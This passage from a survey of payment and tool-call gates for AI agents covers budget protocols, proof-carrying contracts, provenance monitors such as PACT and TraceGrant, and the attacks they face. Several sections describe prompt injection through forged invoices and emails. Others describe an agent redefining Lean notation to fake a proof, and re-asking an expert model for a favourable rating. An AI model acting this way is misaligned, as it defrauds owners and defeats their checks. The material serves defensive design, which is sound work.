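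The sequence in which the system writes its records determines what it can recover after a crash. It first stores the reservation, then, in one step, moves the money to quarantine and stores a signed permit for the exact order. Only after that does it send the order to the gateway, the last program before the bank. If the system crashes between the two writes, its records prove that the order never went out, so it can release the money. If it crashes after the second write, it has to leave the money in quarantine, even if it crashed before sending the order. This sometimes ties up money needlessly, but sending before the second write would be worse, because after a crash the records could show the money as safe to release while the payment could still go through.

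Quarantined money becomes available again only on signed evidence. A receipt shows what the payment cost and frees the rest. A no-effect certificate shows that the gateway never accepted the order and never will. The gateway can guarantee this because each share of the budget carries a generation number. Once the gateway raises the number it requires, it rejects any new order with a lower one. Zhu and Wang call this a fence. An order that the gateway accepted before the fence may still go through, so its money stays quarantined.

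### Who owns the money after a crash or a network failure

When an agent hands money to a helper, the system deducts it from the agent's balance before notifying the helper. A single record then determines who owns the money. The record starts as "pending" and can change only once, to "accepted" or "cancelled". After a crash, both sides check this record. If it is marked "accepted", the money belongs to the helper, even if the helper's books do not show it yet. If it is still "pending", neither side can spend the money, however long they wait.

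If a helper disappears while holding its own money, the controlling program can raise the generation number and install the fence. It must then wait until every transfer and payment by that helper has a final status, which may be "forfeited". Only money that is provably unused moves to a successor.

A network partition is a failure that leaves two groups of machines running but unable to reach each other. During a partition, each group can spend only the budget it already held. A group that has run out must refuse payments, even if the other has thousands of euros left.

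Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this. Suppose two helpers, A and B, share €4,000 that has not been assigned to either, then lose contact, and each must be able to approve a payment from it using only the information it has. If only one helper receives an invoice, that helper must approve it. If both receive one, A cannot distinguish this from the case in which only A has an invoice, so A approves, and B approves for the same reason. The helpers have then spent the €4,000 twice. The firm must therefore either divide the money in advance or accept that some payments will have to wait.

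Zhu and Wang also warn against adding up balances when branches of work merge. If two helpers each report that €1,200 is left, they may be describing the same €1,200. A helper that combines their work may add their budgets together only if the system can show that the two shares do not overlap.

The researchers tested the protocol with a model checker, a program that tries every sequence of events in a small version of a system. With two units of budget and two actors, it found 16,592 distinct states and no violation. They also built a prototype from two programs with separate databases and ran it through ten scenarios with crashes, lost replies, outdated requests and late completions. They killed programs nine times, and a separate checker found that the rules held in all ten scenarios.

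They then weakened the protocol on purpose in two ways to check whether the tests would detect the flaws, and the tests detected both. One version refunded money after a timeout, and the model checker found the overspending in only a few steps. Another accepted outdated budget certificates when it merged two branches, which produced eight claims on four units.

This is good but small-scale evidence for the design. The prototype did not include transfers between separate databases or the merging of budgets, so the evidence for those two operations is the proof and the model checking. The protocol also depends on a gateway that can report an order's outcome and reject outdated orders. A firm whose bank provides only receipts can still keep to its budget, but some of its money may stay in quarantine permanently. A corrupted helper can tie up its whole share by starting payments and never finishing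 them, which does not let it overspend but can keep the firm from paying its suppliers.

The rule holds for each grant separately, so an owner who issues two grants of €10,000 per day on the same account has authorized €20,000 per day.

### Overruns on model calls

Agents have repeatedly overrun their budgets for running costs. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents, dated between 2023 and 2026, from the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects. They involved spending on calls to language models, like the Codex sessions described earlier, not payments to suppliers. The most expensive one cost a single user about $2,150. Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned such problems, so the catalog shows that overruns recur in unrelated software but not how common they are.

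Khan also sorted a wider set of 110 reports by cause, including requests for missing budget features. Retry loops account for 27 of the reports, and 11 involve the race between several helpers. These counts are rough because a second person who sorted the same reports often chose a different cause.

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps an agent may take, which is a poor substitute for limiting cost. Khan ran a retry loop 30 times under each of five existing controls, with a budget of two US cents, and every run exceeded the budget. Three of the controls counted steps or turns. The other two tracked cost, but only after each call had finished, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's own program reserved the estimated cost before each call and never exceeded the budget.

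That program is written in the language Rust, whose compiler also catches some mistakes before the program runs. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, tracks which part of the code owns each value. Khan defined a budget as a value that code can use only once. Spending from it uses it up and produces a smaller budget, while splitting it uses it up and produces two parts. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, hands the same one to two helpers, or spends from the original after splitting it. Khan translated the faulty code from the race into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

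Ordinary arithmetic, not the types, enforces the cap while the program runs, and a correctly locked counter in Python did just as well. With the types, though, a programmer cannot forget the lock, which is useful where several helpers share a budget. The types protect a budget only inside one running program, so helpers on separate machines need stored records like Zhu and Wang's. None of the 21 projects in the catalog is written in Rust, which also limits the types' reach.

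Reserving money is also more wasteful for model calls than for invoices, because nobody knows what a call will cost until it ends. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Even that may be too little for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover.

### Budgeting risk instead of money

A budget in euros treats €4,800 to a supplier of ten years' standing the same as €4,800 to one that the owner added yesterday. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a budget for possible losses instead. Before an action runs, the gate calculates a reserve:

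reserve = estimated extra loss + safety margin

The extra loss is measured against a safe default, a less consequential action that the contract fixes in advance. For a large payment, the safe default is a draft that waits for a person's approval. If the reserve fits within the remaining risk budget, the gate deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default.

Suppose the firm has a risk budget of €1,500. The payment to the old supplier might need a reserve of €50, which leaves €1,450. The payment to the new supplier might need €2,000, so the gate saves it as a draft for the owner. Unlike a reservation of money, the €50 does not return to the budget when the payment turns out well.

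When the gate allows an action, it issues a signed token that specifies the exact action and the maximum charge to the risk budget. If circumstances change before the action runs and the action's reserve would now exceed that maximum, the token is no longer valid. The gate must then calculate a new reserve or fall back on the safe default.

Small payments need no reserve in Chen's basic design, and this creates a loophole. With a risk budget of 500, the gate refuses a $500 refund because its reserve is 675. But ten coupons of $50 each count as small, so they all go through. Chen closed the loophole by calculating the reserve from the customer's total E over a period:

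reserve = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons now require a reserve of 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the refund. If the gate reserved budget for each coupon separately, it would still issue seven coupons, worth $350, before the budget ran short. Chen's gate therefore calculates the reserve for the whole bundle before it issues the first coupon, which works only if it can identify the coupons as belonging together.

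The main objection is that the risk estimates may be wrong. Chen shows that total losses will stay within total reserves with probability at least 1 − α, provided that each reserve is sufficient with probability at least 1 − αₛ and the αₛ values sum to at most α. If an α of 5% is spread evenly over 100 actions, each reserve has to be sufficient at least 99.95% of the time. A small firm will have far too few losses on record to verify such a precise estimate. Chen left testing this assumption on fresh data to a later version, so the guarantee depends on estimates that nobody has yet checked in this way.

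A trial with a real database shows another weakness. Three models worked on two clean-up tasks, and with a risk budget of 500 none of the 30 runs caused a loss. In all five of their runs with a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted a table that the business still needed. The third did so in two of its five runs. The gate had correctly rated the deletion as very risky, at about 6,359, but allowed it because it fell within the budget. An owner who sets a risk budget therefore has to consider the worst single action it would allow. A firm should also keep its €10,000 daily limit, since that limit does not depend on an estimate of risk.

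## Proof obligations: what must be shown before a tool call runs

Chen's gate allows a payment when an estimate of its risk fits within a budget. A stricter gate refuses every call until someone has shown that it keeps the owner's conditions. A proof obligation is the precise statement that someone has to show to be true before a particular call may run. On a day when the firm has already committed €4,000 of its €10,000, one obligation for invoice 204 is

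4,000 + 4,800 ≤ 10,000

and another is that the account number in the call is on the approved list. Whether the agent got the right amount and account number in the first place is a question of evidence, which the next section covers.

The owner sets the conditions that a tool call must meet, and the gate turns them into a statement about the specific call. The agent must show that the statement is true, because it proposed the call. A checker inside the gate then tests the agent's argument without having to trust the agent.

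The agent must not be allowed to write the statement it has to prove. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives an example from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A few lines of Lean can redefine the notation so that the written obligation becomes "True". The agent's proof is then valid but proves nothing about the payment. Agents have already used this kind of trick on a system that accepted Lean proofs. The gate must therefore build the statement from the agreed definitions and ignore any version the agent supplies.

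A proof here is a derivation that a program can check step by step. Some designers use the word more loosely. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Zexun Wang (2026) attaches approval receipts, recorded assumptions and material for replay to each action. An auditor can use these to reconstruct who approved a payment, but they do not establish that the payment was within its limits.

### Proof-carrying code

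The idea comes from operating systems, where the kernel, the part that controls the whole machine, may have to run a program from an unknown source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a kernel that publishes a safety policy. The program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code, and Necula developed it further in a 1997 paper.

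Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the rules. Similarly, a sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Proof-carrying code makes the untrusted supplier of a program produce the proof. If the supplier makes a mistake or cheats, the proof fails and the program does not run. The kernel's owner has to trust the checker, which can be a small program, but not the supplier.

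### Deciding a call or checking an argument

The gates in the earlier sections are policy engines, which means that they decide by themselves whether to allow a call. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a policy engine written in Lean. It allows a call exactly when

- at least one permit covers the call,
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it,
- no prohibition applies, and
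- the engine could evaluate all of these rules without an error.

No permit can override a requirement. If an owner writes a €1,000 cap for one supplier as a requirement, the cap therefore applies even when a permit allows more. Adding the cap as a new policy in AESP would not have that effect. Missing or malformed data leads to a refusal.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the engine's decisions always match the mathematical meaning of its rules. Lean checks this proof once, when somebody builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. The researchers tested the engine on five small and mid-sized Qwen models serving simulated customers in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the engine, the models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, compared with none when they used it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the engine, 70.9% when its refusals came with reasons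 and 68.9% when they didn't. The difference between the first two rates could be chance.

In a second test, direct prompt injection succeeded in 5.9% of cases with the engine, down from 57.9%. This drop overstates the engine's benefit because the agents had no permission to change anything. Their success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Most of the work of using a policy engine comes before the first call. Translating the customer-service policies into Lean took 45 rules and 583 lines to cover 43 tools. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand. The proof cannot reveal a rule that misstates what the shop wanted. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a similar translation for finance, starting from SEC Rule 15c3-5 on risk controls and FINRA Rule 3110 on supervision, both American rules for securities firms.

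A proof checker only has to verify the argument for the case in front of it, so an owner can impose any condition that can be stated precisely, even one that no program could always decide. In exchange, the agent has to find a proof for each call. A faulty proof shows only that this argument fails, so the result is closer to "cannot decide" than to "reject". The call does not run in either case.

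Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a budget of €2,000 for three hotel nights. A policy that caps each night at €600 protects the budget, but it refuses a first night at €900 followed by two at €500 each, which would cost only €1,900. A proof checker would accept all three bookings.

The example slightly understates what policy engines can do, since one that tracks the running total, as AESP does, would also accept these calls. Ciliberto and colleagues prove more generally that no safe gate with the same information can allow a call whose obligation is false. If no program can decide the obligation in every case, any safe policy engine must refuse some calls that a proof could have justified. A firm that only checks sums and lists of suppliers will rarely meet such a case, and a policy engine is the cheaper choice for that firm.

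### The contract and its obligations

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the two parties may be an owner and the owner's own assistant, or a client and another company's agent. They sign a contract with six parts:

- Σ, the possible states of the records that matter, such as commitments, ratings and sent documents;
- C, the clauses, which must hold in every state while the contract is active;
- View, which determines how much of the state the agent can see;
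- 𝒯, the tools that the agent may call;
- ctrl, a control step that only the gate can run;
- stop, a test of whether the contract is inactive.

Every tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i starting in state s may pass through state s′. The model can leave out how the tool works inside, but it must cover every state that could arise, including those after a refusal or a timeout and those that other people cause in the meantime.

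The gate derives the obligation from these parts. If the agent sees the view v, it must prove the following for every active state s that satisfies C and has View(s) = v:

1. there is at least one state s′ with D(i, s, s′), and
2. every state s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

The first condition is needed because if the model listed no results for a call, "every result satisfies C" would automatically be true, and the gate would allow a call whose effects are unknown. The second condition covers the whole call, including its intermediate states.

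A contract might require the firm's commitments for the day to stay within €10,000. The payment tool enters €4,800 in a ledger before sending the order, so its model has two possible results, an unchanged ledger or a ledger with one new entry. If the agent can see that commitments stand at €4,000, it has to prove that 4,000 + 4,800 ≤ 10,000.

If the agent cannot see the total, it has to prove the clause for every total up to €10,000, which is impossible. But it is enough for the agent to see that at least €5,000 is left, because the total then cannot exceed €5,000, and €5,000 + €4,800 is below the limit. An owner who hides information from an agent therefore still has to show it enough to prove that its payments are allowed.

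Ciliberto and colleagues call their gate the Airlock. The agent runs inside it, in a sandbox whose only connection to the outside is the contract's tools. The Airlock holds the money and documents that the contract covers, checks each proof, executes the call if the proof is correct, and logs the proof and the call. Its software is open, and both parties can verify which version is running before signing the contract.

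Between calls, the Airlock runs the control step, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Because a proof takes time to prepare, the agent has to prove that its call will stay safe through a stated number of control steps. The Airlock does not execute the call if more steps than that have passed, or another call has run, since the agent got its view.

### One booking that runs and one that does not

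In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000;
- the passport goes only to the consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an expert, here a language model whose prompt both parties fixed at signing. The Airlock also holds €300 in escrow. The agency receives it when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

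The agent asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora, and the Airlock records an 8. The agent then proposes to book Aurora for the first night for up to €900. No money is committed yet, so the total after the call will be either €0 or €900. The call doesn't send the passport to anyone, and the only hotel it can add to the bookings is rated 8. Every possible result satisfies all three clauses, so the agent's proof passes and the Airlock makes the booking.

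Earlier, the agent had tried to book Hotel Belvedere for €260, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The price was acceptable, but Belvedere had no recorded rating, so the call could have resulted in a booking that breaks the third clause. The obligation was therefore false and had no correct proof. The Airlock refused the call, and it needed no information about the commission to do so. It also refuses when someone posing as the visa office emails the agent and persuades it to send the passport to another address.

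The budget clause can count money that was never spent. The ledger never removes or lowers an entry, because a late charge might still arrive. If Aurora turned the booking down, the €900 would still count against the budget, leaving €1,100 for all three nights. Zhu and Wang's protocol can release such money if the gateway certifies that the order had no effect.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the commitment theorem, once the contract has started, its records satisfy every clause at every instant until it closes. This is true no matter what calls and proofs the agent sends, even if the agent is trying to break the contract.

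The proof goes through the operations one at a time. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. If the next operation is a control step, a proof made before the contract started shows that the step preserves the clauses. If it is a call by the agent, the Airlock has checked a proof that covers every state in the tool's model, and the model covers every state the tool can produce. In both cases, the operation after it also starts from a state that satisfies the clauses.

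According to the completion theorem, every contract that ends is exactly one of void, settled or terminated. It is void if the conditions for starting were not met, settled if the agent proved the goal, and terminated if the control step found a reason to end it, such as a refused visa. The agency can collect the €300 only once the agent has proved that the work is done, and the family cannot then withhold it.

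If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination must begin by then. Neither theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip, since the agent may find no proofs before the deadline. The refund covers only the escrow, so if the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked all three nights, the contract does not recover the hotel money.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their results in Lean. The results depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well. The failures in the table are examples.

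| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false statement through |
| Coverage | The model includes every state the tool can produce | A retry enters €900 twice, but the model allows one entry |
| Control | The Airlock's own steps start the contract properly and preserve the clauses | The control step leaves too little time to close by day 30 |
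| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved, and only once | Someone changes the hotel after the check |
| Fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly | Aurora charges €950 on a €900 booking |
| Adequacy | The clauses are enough for the protection the parties want | The family needs a hotel near the consulate, but no clause mentions location |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also knows the family's card number |

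The first four are enough to prove the commitment theorem, which concerns the records. Protecting the actual money also requires fidelity and adequacy. Isolation lets the designers establish coverage and fidelity once, for any agent, instead of examining what each agent might do outside the Airlock.

### From the records to the bank account

A tool model may not match the tool. For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with a chain of inequalities for each payment order:

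amount charged ≤ limit of the order ≤ amount in the ledger

The ledger amounts add up to no more than the budget, so the actual charges cannot exceed it either. This holds only if the Airlock writes each ledger entry before it sends the order, and the payment provider never charges more than the order allows. If the provider tolerates charges 2% above the limit, the ledger has to record €4,896 for invoice 204 instead of €4,800.

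No proof about the contract can make the provider keep to its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues propose listing each remaining assumption before signing, with the evidence for it and the party responsible for it. They acknowledge that a provider's promise to pay for its failures does not replace evidence that it respects the limits. The work need not start over for every contract, since a payment module with a tested routine and known conditions can serve many of them.

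The clauses themselves can state the wrong aim. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest an AI assistant that looks for unwanted outcomes the contract permits and shows them to the parties before they sign.

The guarantee can fail if the agent has a way to spend money outside the Airlock. Suppose the agent spends €1,500 with the family's card while the Airlock's ledger stands at €1,900. The ledger is wrong if nobody adds the €1,500, but adding it breaks the budget clause. The designers could extend the tool models to include such spending, but then every call would have a possible result that breaks the clause, so the agent could not prove that any call complies.

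The system can restrict the agent's access by keeping credentials with the Airlock and making the Airlock the sandbox's only network connection. Complete isolation is not strictly necessary. For example, the family could leave the agent a card with a hard limit of €200 if the contract set aside €200 of the budget for it.

Many agents run on a model provider's servers, so the connection to the provider often has to stay open. The provider receives whatever the agent sees. This is one reason to hide the passport's contents from the agent, which can send the document without reading it.

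### When a proof is hard to find

No general procedure can prove every true obligation, and the agent may find a proof too late. In either case, a safe payment does not go out. This is unlikely with the firm's budget, because Lean can automatically prove an inequality between known numbers. It is a real risk when a clause depends on hidden information or on many possible responses from outside services.

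Ciliberto and colleagues reply that the agent can hand the obligation to a specialized prover, and that a payment module can include ready-made lemmas, such as a proven maximum for the charge. The prover doesn't have to be trusted, because the Airlock checks the result. For crypto wallet transactions, an automatic solver can sometimes produce the whole proof, as a later section describes.

How well this works in practice is still unknown. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much overhead the proofs add. They call for tests that count completed tasks as well as blocked violations, because a gate that refused everything would get a perfect score if only blocked violations counted.

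Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that their engine had refused because of a wrong value and searched for a small change that would make each call permissible. For instance, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, a request for 70 can be reduced to 40. The search found a change and proved it permissible in 88 cases, in a median time of 2 milliseconds, so proofs about rules of this kind evidently take little time. However, the searches ran after the tests, so no agent received the corrected calls. A smaller amount may also be the wrong correction for an invoice, because the supplier is still owed the rest.

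### Asking again until the answer is favourable

Some conditions require judgment, and an agent may try to get the judgment it needs by asking repeatedly. Suppose the Belvedere hotel deserves a 5, but the expert model gives it at least a 7 one time in ten. If the agent is allowed to ask ten times and the answers are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one such rating (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). It could then book the hotel with a valid proof, since the clause requires only a recorded rating of at least 7.

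The travel contract prevents this by recording the first answer. If Belvedere gets a 5 and the agent asks again with the same evidence, the Airlock returns the recorded 5, so the chance of a lucky rating stays at one in ten. But an unlucky first answer is also permanent, so the family loses a good hotel if the expert happens to underrate it.

Changing evidence is a harder problem. Say the firm's contract uses an expert to judge whether a delivery note covers invoice 204. The first scan is missing the second page, and the expert answers no. When the missing page arrives, the firm should want a new answer. But if any new document reopens the question, the agent can keep adding irrelevant pages and asking again until it gets a yes.

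Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the contract specify what evidence the expert receives, when new evidence permits another assessment, and how many attempts the agent has. They also recommend testing the expert on borderline and manipulated examples before signing. They do not claim to have shown that these measures work. Having a fixed routine collect the evidence would help, because an agent that chooses the documents can leave out unfavourable ones even if it has only one attempt.

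Reassessment also conflicts with the travel contract, which requires every booked hotel to have a rating of at least 7 at every instant. If a new assessment could lower Aurora's rating from 8 to 6 after the booking, asking for one could break the contract. The agent could not prove that asking is safe, so the Airlock would refuse the request. The parties would have to write the clause differently, for instance by requiring a rating of at least 7 only at the time of booking and giving the agent a way to cancel if the rating later falls.

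### Conditions before and after each step

A simpler kind of proof treats a task as a series of steps, each with a precondition that must hold before it and a postcondition that holds afterwards. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds certificates for agents' actions this way. Lean checks the conditions for each step, and the certificates combine into one certificate for the whole series.

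For invoice 204, a certificate could look like this:

- Precondition: the invoice is unpaid, its payee is approved, and at least €4,800 is available.
- Action: pay €4,800.
- Postcondition: the invoice is marked as paid, and €4,800 less is available.

If the firm has €8,000 available, the postcondition leaves €3,200. A second payment of €4,800 would fail its precondition, so the gate could reject the plan before any money moved. The certificate would also catch a duplicate payment of invoice 204, because the first payment makes "the invoice is unpaid" false. A contract with only a budget clause would let the duplicate through on a day with no other payments, so its owner would have to add a clause against paying an invoice twice.

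Preconditions and postconditions are easier to read than a contract with a full model of every tool, but they don't cover the time between them. A postcondition describes a finished step, so the agent can't rely on it if the connection drops and nobody knows whether the bank received the order. The ledger in Proof-Carrying Contracts starts counting the €4,800 before the order is sent, whatever happens next.

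Koomullil tested the certificates on agents that worked with files in a sandbox. The system blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and did not block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. It missed the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance because its conditions were incomplete, and about a third of the unsafe actions satisfied all of them. A developer could use the log to find which conditions to extend, but only after the attacks had gone through.

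In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use preconditions and postconditions to check a whole workflow before it runs. They assume that when a step's precondition holds, the model can achieve its postcondition. This is reasonable for finding flaws in a plan, and workflows that passed the check did about 12% better on average than those that failed it. A payment gate cannot rely on that assumption, because a forged invoice may cause the model to do something else. The actual payment call therefore needs its own check, even in a workflow that has passed.

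## Evidence for the payee, the amount and other facts behind a payment

A proof that 4,000 + 4,800 ≤ 10,000 doesn't depend on who receives the €4,800. The firm's list of approved account numbers prevents payments to strangers, but not every owner can write such a list. An agent that refunds customers, for example, has to pay accounts that nobody knew in advance. If its grant allows refunds of up to €500 and it takes the account number from a hostile email, it can pay a thief without exceeding any limit.

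*PROVISO* (2026) describes a similar failure in a banking test. The user wanted to pay the extra amount due after Spotify's price rose 10%. The subject line of a past transaction contained a different account number and an instruction to change a scheduled payment. The agent proposed a call that redirected a scheduled payment to that account, and a guard model meant to catch unsafe calls allowed it.

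An account number in the agent's context, which is the text the model has read so far, may not be one the payee uses. It also may not come from a source the owner has authorized to supply it, such as the firm's supplier register. A number can meet one of these conditions without the other, since a fraudster can quote a supplier's true account number to look genuine, and the register can still list an account the supplier has closed. The gate usually can't tell whether a number is correct, but it can check where the number came from, so the owner should choose reliable sources that outsiders can't edit.

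### Tracing each argument to its source

A payment call usually combines values from several sources. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gate has to check each value separately. Refusing every call that contains outside text would block most useful work, but accepting such calls whole could let the text of an invoice determine who gets paid.

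Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role. Content, such as the body of a message, may come from anywhere. Targets, such as recipients and account numbers, need a more trusted source, as do commands and passwords. PACT ranks sources from trusted constants through the user's instructions and tool outputs down to external content. A value computed from two others gets the lower of their ranks:

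trust(combined value) = min(trust₁, trust₂)

An amount calculated from the owner's discount rate and a price on a web page therefore counts as external.

In AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest of five models, but agents using those models completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. They still completed 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. Much of the remaining difficulty is in labelling. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right. A firm with three payment tools can assign the roles by hand, but it still needs software to trace the sources.

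The agent must not supply these labels. A model that copied an account number from an email could still label it "from the supplier register". *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls a check self-attested when the party being checked supplies the value it examines. In *ToolFence*, a controller outside the model labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. An account number that the agent looked up counts only if it came from the source the user named.

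A value from the right source may still be the wrong one. Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 204 but takes another supplier's account number from the register. The register is a permitted source, and the number is on the approved list. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents 50 test cases of this kind, such as an email that should go to the user's manager but has the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on sources alone let all 50 through. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user requested, and it stopped all 50 without blocking any of 50 legitimate tasks. A stricter check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 but rejected 16 legitimate tasks, because people write "my manager" rather than an address. The tests gave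 IntentFlow a correct description of each request, so these results don't show how often it would misread one.

An attacker can also target the rule that decides which source prevails when they conflict. In one test from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent has to check invoices for fraud, and a planted note dismisses mismatched account numbers, which are real warning signs, as leftovers from a bank migration. The owner therefore has to set the rule about sources before the agent reads any documents.

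### How TraceGrant turns a request into a contract

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, describe a gate that works in this order. A language model first drafts a contract from the user's request and a fixed list of tools, without seeing any outside content. The contract has four parts, filled in here for invoice 204:

| Part | What it sets | For invoice 204 |
|---|---|---|
| MAY | Permitted actions, their limits and their number | One payment order of up to €5,000 from the current account |
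| MUST | The steps of the task and their order | Read the invoice record, look up the supplier in the register, then pay |
| BIND | The source of each argument that carries authority | Amount from invoice record 204; account number from that supplier's entry in the register |
| VERIFY | What must be true before a step counts as done | The bank has accepted an order with exactly these values |

An ordinary program then checks the draft for problems such as steps that depend on each other in a circle and arguments without a permitted source. A draft that fails never becomes a contract. The program cannot check whether the draft matches what the owner meant.

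Liao and colleagues call the steps under MUST "obligations", meaning tasks to complete, not proof obligations. An obligation is pending until the steps before it are finished. It then becomes active, and is verified once the required evidence or result arrives. It can also be waived if the contract provides for an exemption.

Invoice 204 moves through these states as follows.

1. Reading the invoice is active, so the agent opens record 204. The gate enters the amount of €4,800 in its evidence ledger because the source, the query and the type of field all match the contract. It would not have admitted a figure from record 205.
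2. The register look-up becomes active. The agent finds the supplier's entry, and the account number enters the ledger.
3. The payment becomes active, and the agent proposes it. For both the amount and the account number, the gate requires a typed proof, which refers to a ledger entry or to the owner's own words and states how the value follows from it. This is a record of origin and calculation, not a mathematical proof.
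4. The gate issues a certificate for this exact call, which the system can use only once.
5. After the bank responds, the gate compares the executed payment with the certificate. Only then does it mark the step as verified and let the agent report that invoice 204 is paid.

The agent can still read text outside the ledger, but that text can't support an argument. Suppose a letter attached to the invoice gives a new bank account number, and the agent proposes to pay into that account. No ledger entry supports the number, so TraceGrant returns the verdict "proof gap" and identifies the missing evidence, and the agent can go back to the register. TraceGrant returns "deny" if the contract does not allow the action at all, for instance a second payment when the contract permits only one.

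TraceGrant has a further verdict, which is to ask the user to approve the exact call through a separate, authenticated channel. It uses this verdict when outside text in a message field looks dangerous, for example because it contains a script or a password.

The rules for calculation and selection are equally strict. The agent could deduct a 2% discount and pay €4,704 only if BIND allowed that calculation. If the register had two entries for the supplier, a fixed rule, not the model, would have to select exactly one.

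### Two attacks that TraceGrant missed

None of the 949 attack cases in AgentDojo succeeded against TraceGrant, compared with 9.64% when the agent had no defence. In Agent Security Bench, another test collection, none of 400 succeeded, compared with 85%. Without attacks, agents using TraceGrant completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, down from 85.3%, and took an average of 30 seconds per task instead of 23.

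The checks on individual calls are essential. When Liao and colleagues sent 82 unauthorized calls directly to the gate, it refused them all. With the same contracts but without these checks, it refused only 11.4%.

They then used full knowledge of how TraceGrant works to design attacks for 100 high-risk cases. Two succeeded, both involving payments. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had changed the account number and amount in that file. The contract named the file as the source of both values, so the typed proofs were valid and the money went to the attacker. In the other, a landlord's notice announced a new rent and a new account number. The contract had a rule for the amount but none for the recipient, which the payment tool treats as optional, and the agent redirected the rent to the new account.

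The firm's contract would resist the first attack better because the account number comes from the register, which a supplier's letter cannot change. That protection disappears if the agent can update the register. The amount is less protected, because if the invoice record merely copies a forged bill for €4,900, the evidence will support that figure. The firm therefore needs a second source for the amount, such as its own purchase order. Liao and colleagues also suggest authenticating individual fields and asking the user to confirm critical changes.

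The second attack reveals a gap in the contract itself. Liao and colleagues had compared the contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with handmade ones and found none that allowed too much. That comparison can't reveal an optional argument that the handmade contracts also leave unrestricted. A gate should refuse any call that contains an account number with no rule for its source, even if that argument is optional.

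### Why correct information does not authorize an action

Accurate evidence does not always permit an agent's intended use of it. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues this for agents at financial firms. "Momentum is strong" may be a fair description of a stock. "Buy now" is a recommendation, which requires a check that the investment suits the customer, and sending the order requires permission to trade. A fluent model can go from description to recommendation to order without any new evidence.

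Tang and colleagues' system, SAGE-Fin, first converts a proposal into a typed candidate, a structured record of the requested effect. The type determines which evidence the system needs. A fee quote needs the current fee schedule and the customer's price tier. A live trade needs a fresh price, estimates of trading costs, risk controls, test results for the strategy and the user's authorization. They use the term "coverage debt" for any required evidence that is missing or out of date.

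For trades, the possible levels of authority are

blocked < diagnostic < educational < paper trade < small live trade

where a paper trade is a simulation without money. The system calculates the highest level allowed by the candidate's type, the coverage debt, the state of the account and, optionally, market conditions. It then takes the lowest of these:

authority = min(type, coverage, state, market)

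Because of the minimum, a strong trading signal cannot make up for missing evidence. A proposed live trade with a fresh price but no estimate of trading costs becomes a paper trade. If the customer's price tier is out of date, the agent can explain where to find the fee but cannot quote it.

An approved effect needs a receipt of the right kind for that exact message, order or policy change. A record that the firm has reserved money for a trade does not count as permission to place the order. In the prototype, the gate rejected a trade in Apple shares even though its budget was reserved, because the evidence was stale, the proposal used the language of profit, and the risk controls were missing. A small Microsoft trade passed, with the position capped at 0.5%. Just before the effect, the gate checks again that the receipt's conditions still hold (see the next section).

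Tang and colleagues tested the rules on 616 cases they had written, and the prototype gave the expected answer in every one. They point out that this shows only that the program follows its rules, since they wrote the rules and the expected answers together. A simpler filter, which looked for forbidden wording and the presence of evidence, approved 296 of the 587 cases that the full rules reject.

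The part of SAGE-Fin that controls messages to customers has also run on a real digital-asset platform. An operational team separate from the developers reviewed it favourably, but Tang and colleagues report no measured effect. The controls on trades exist only as a prototype.

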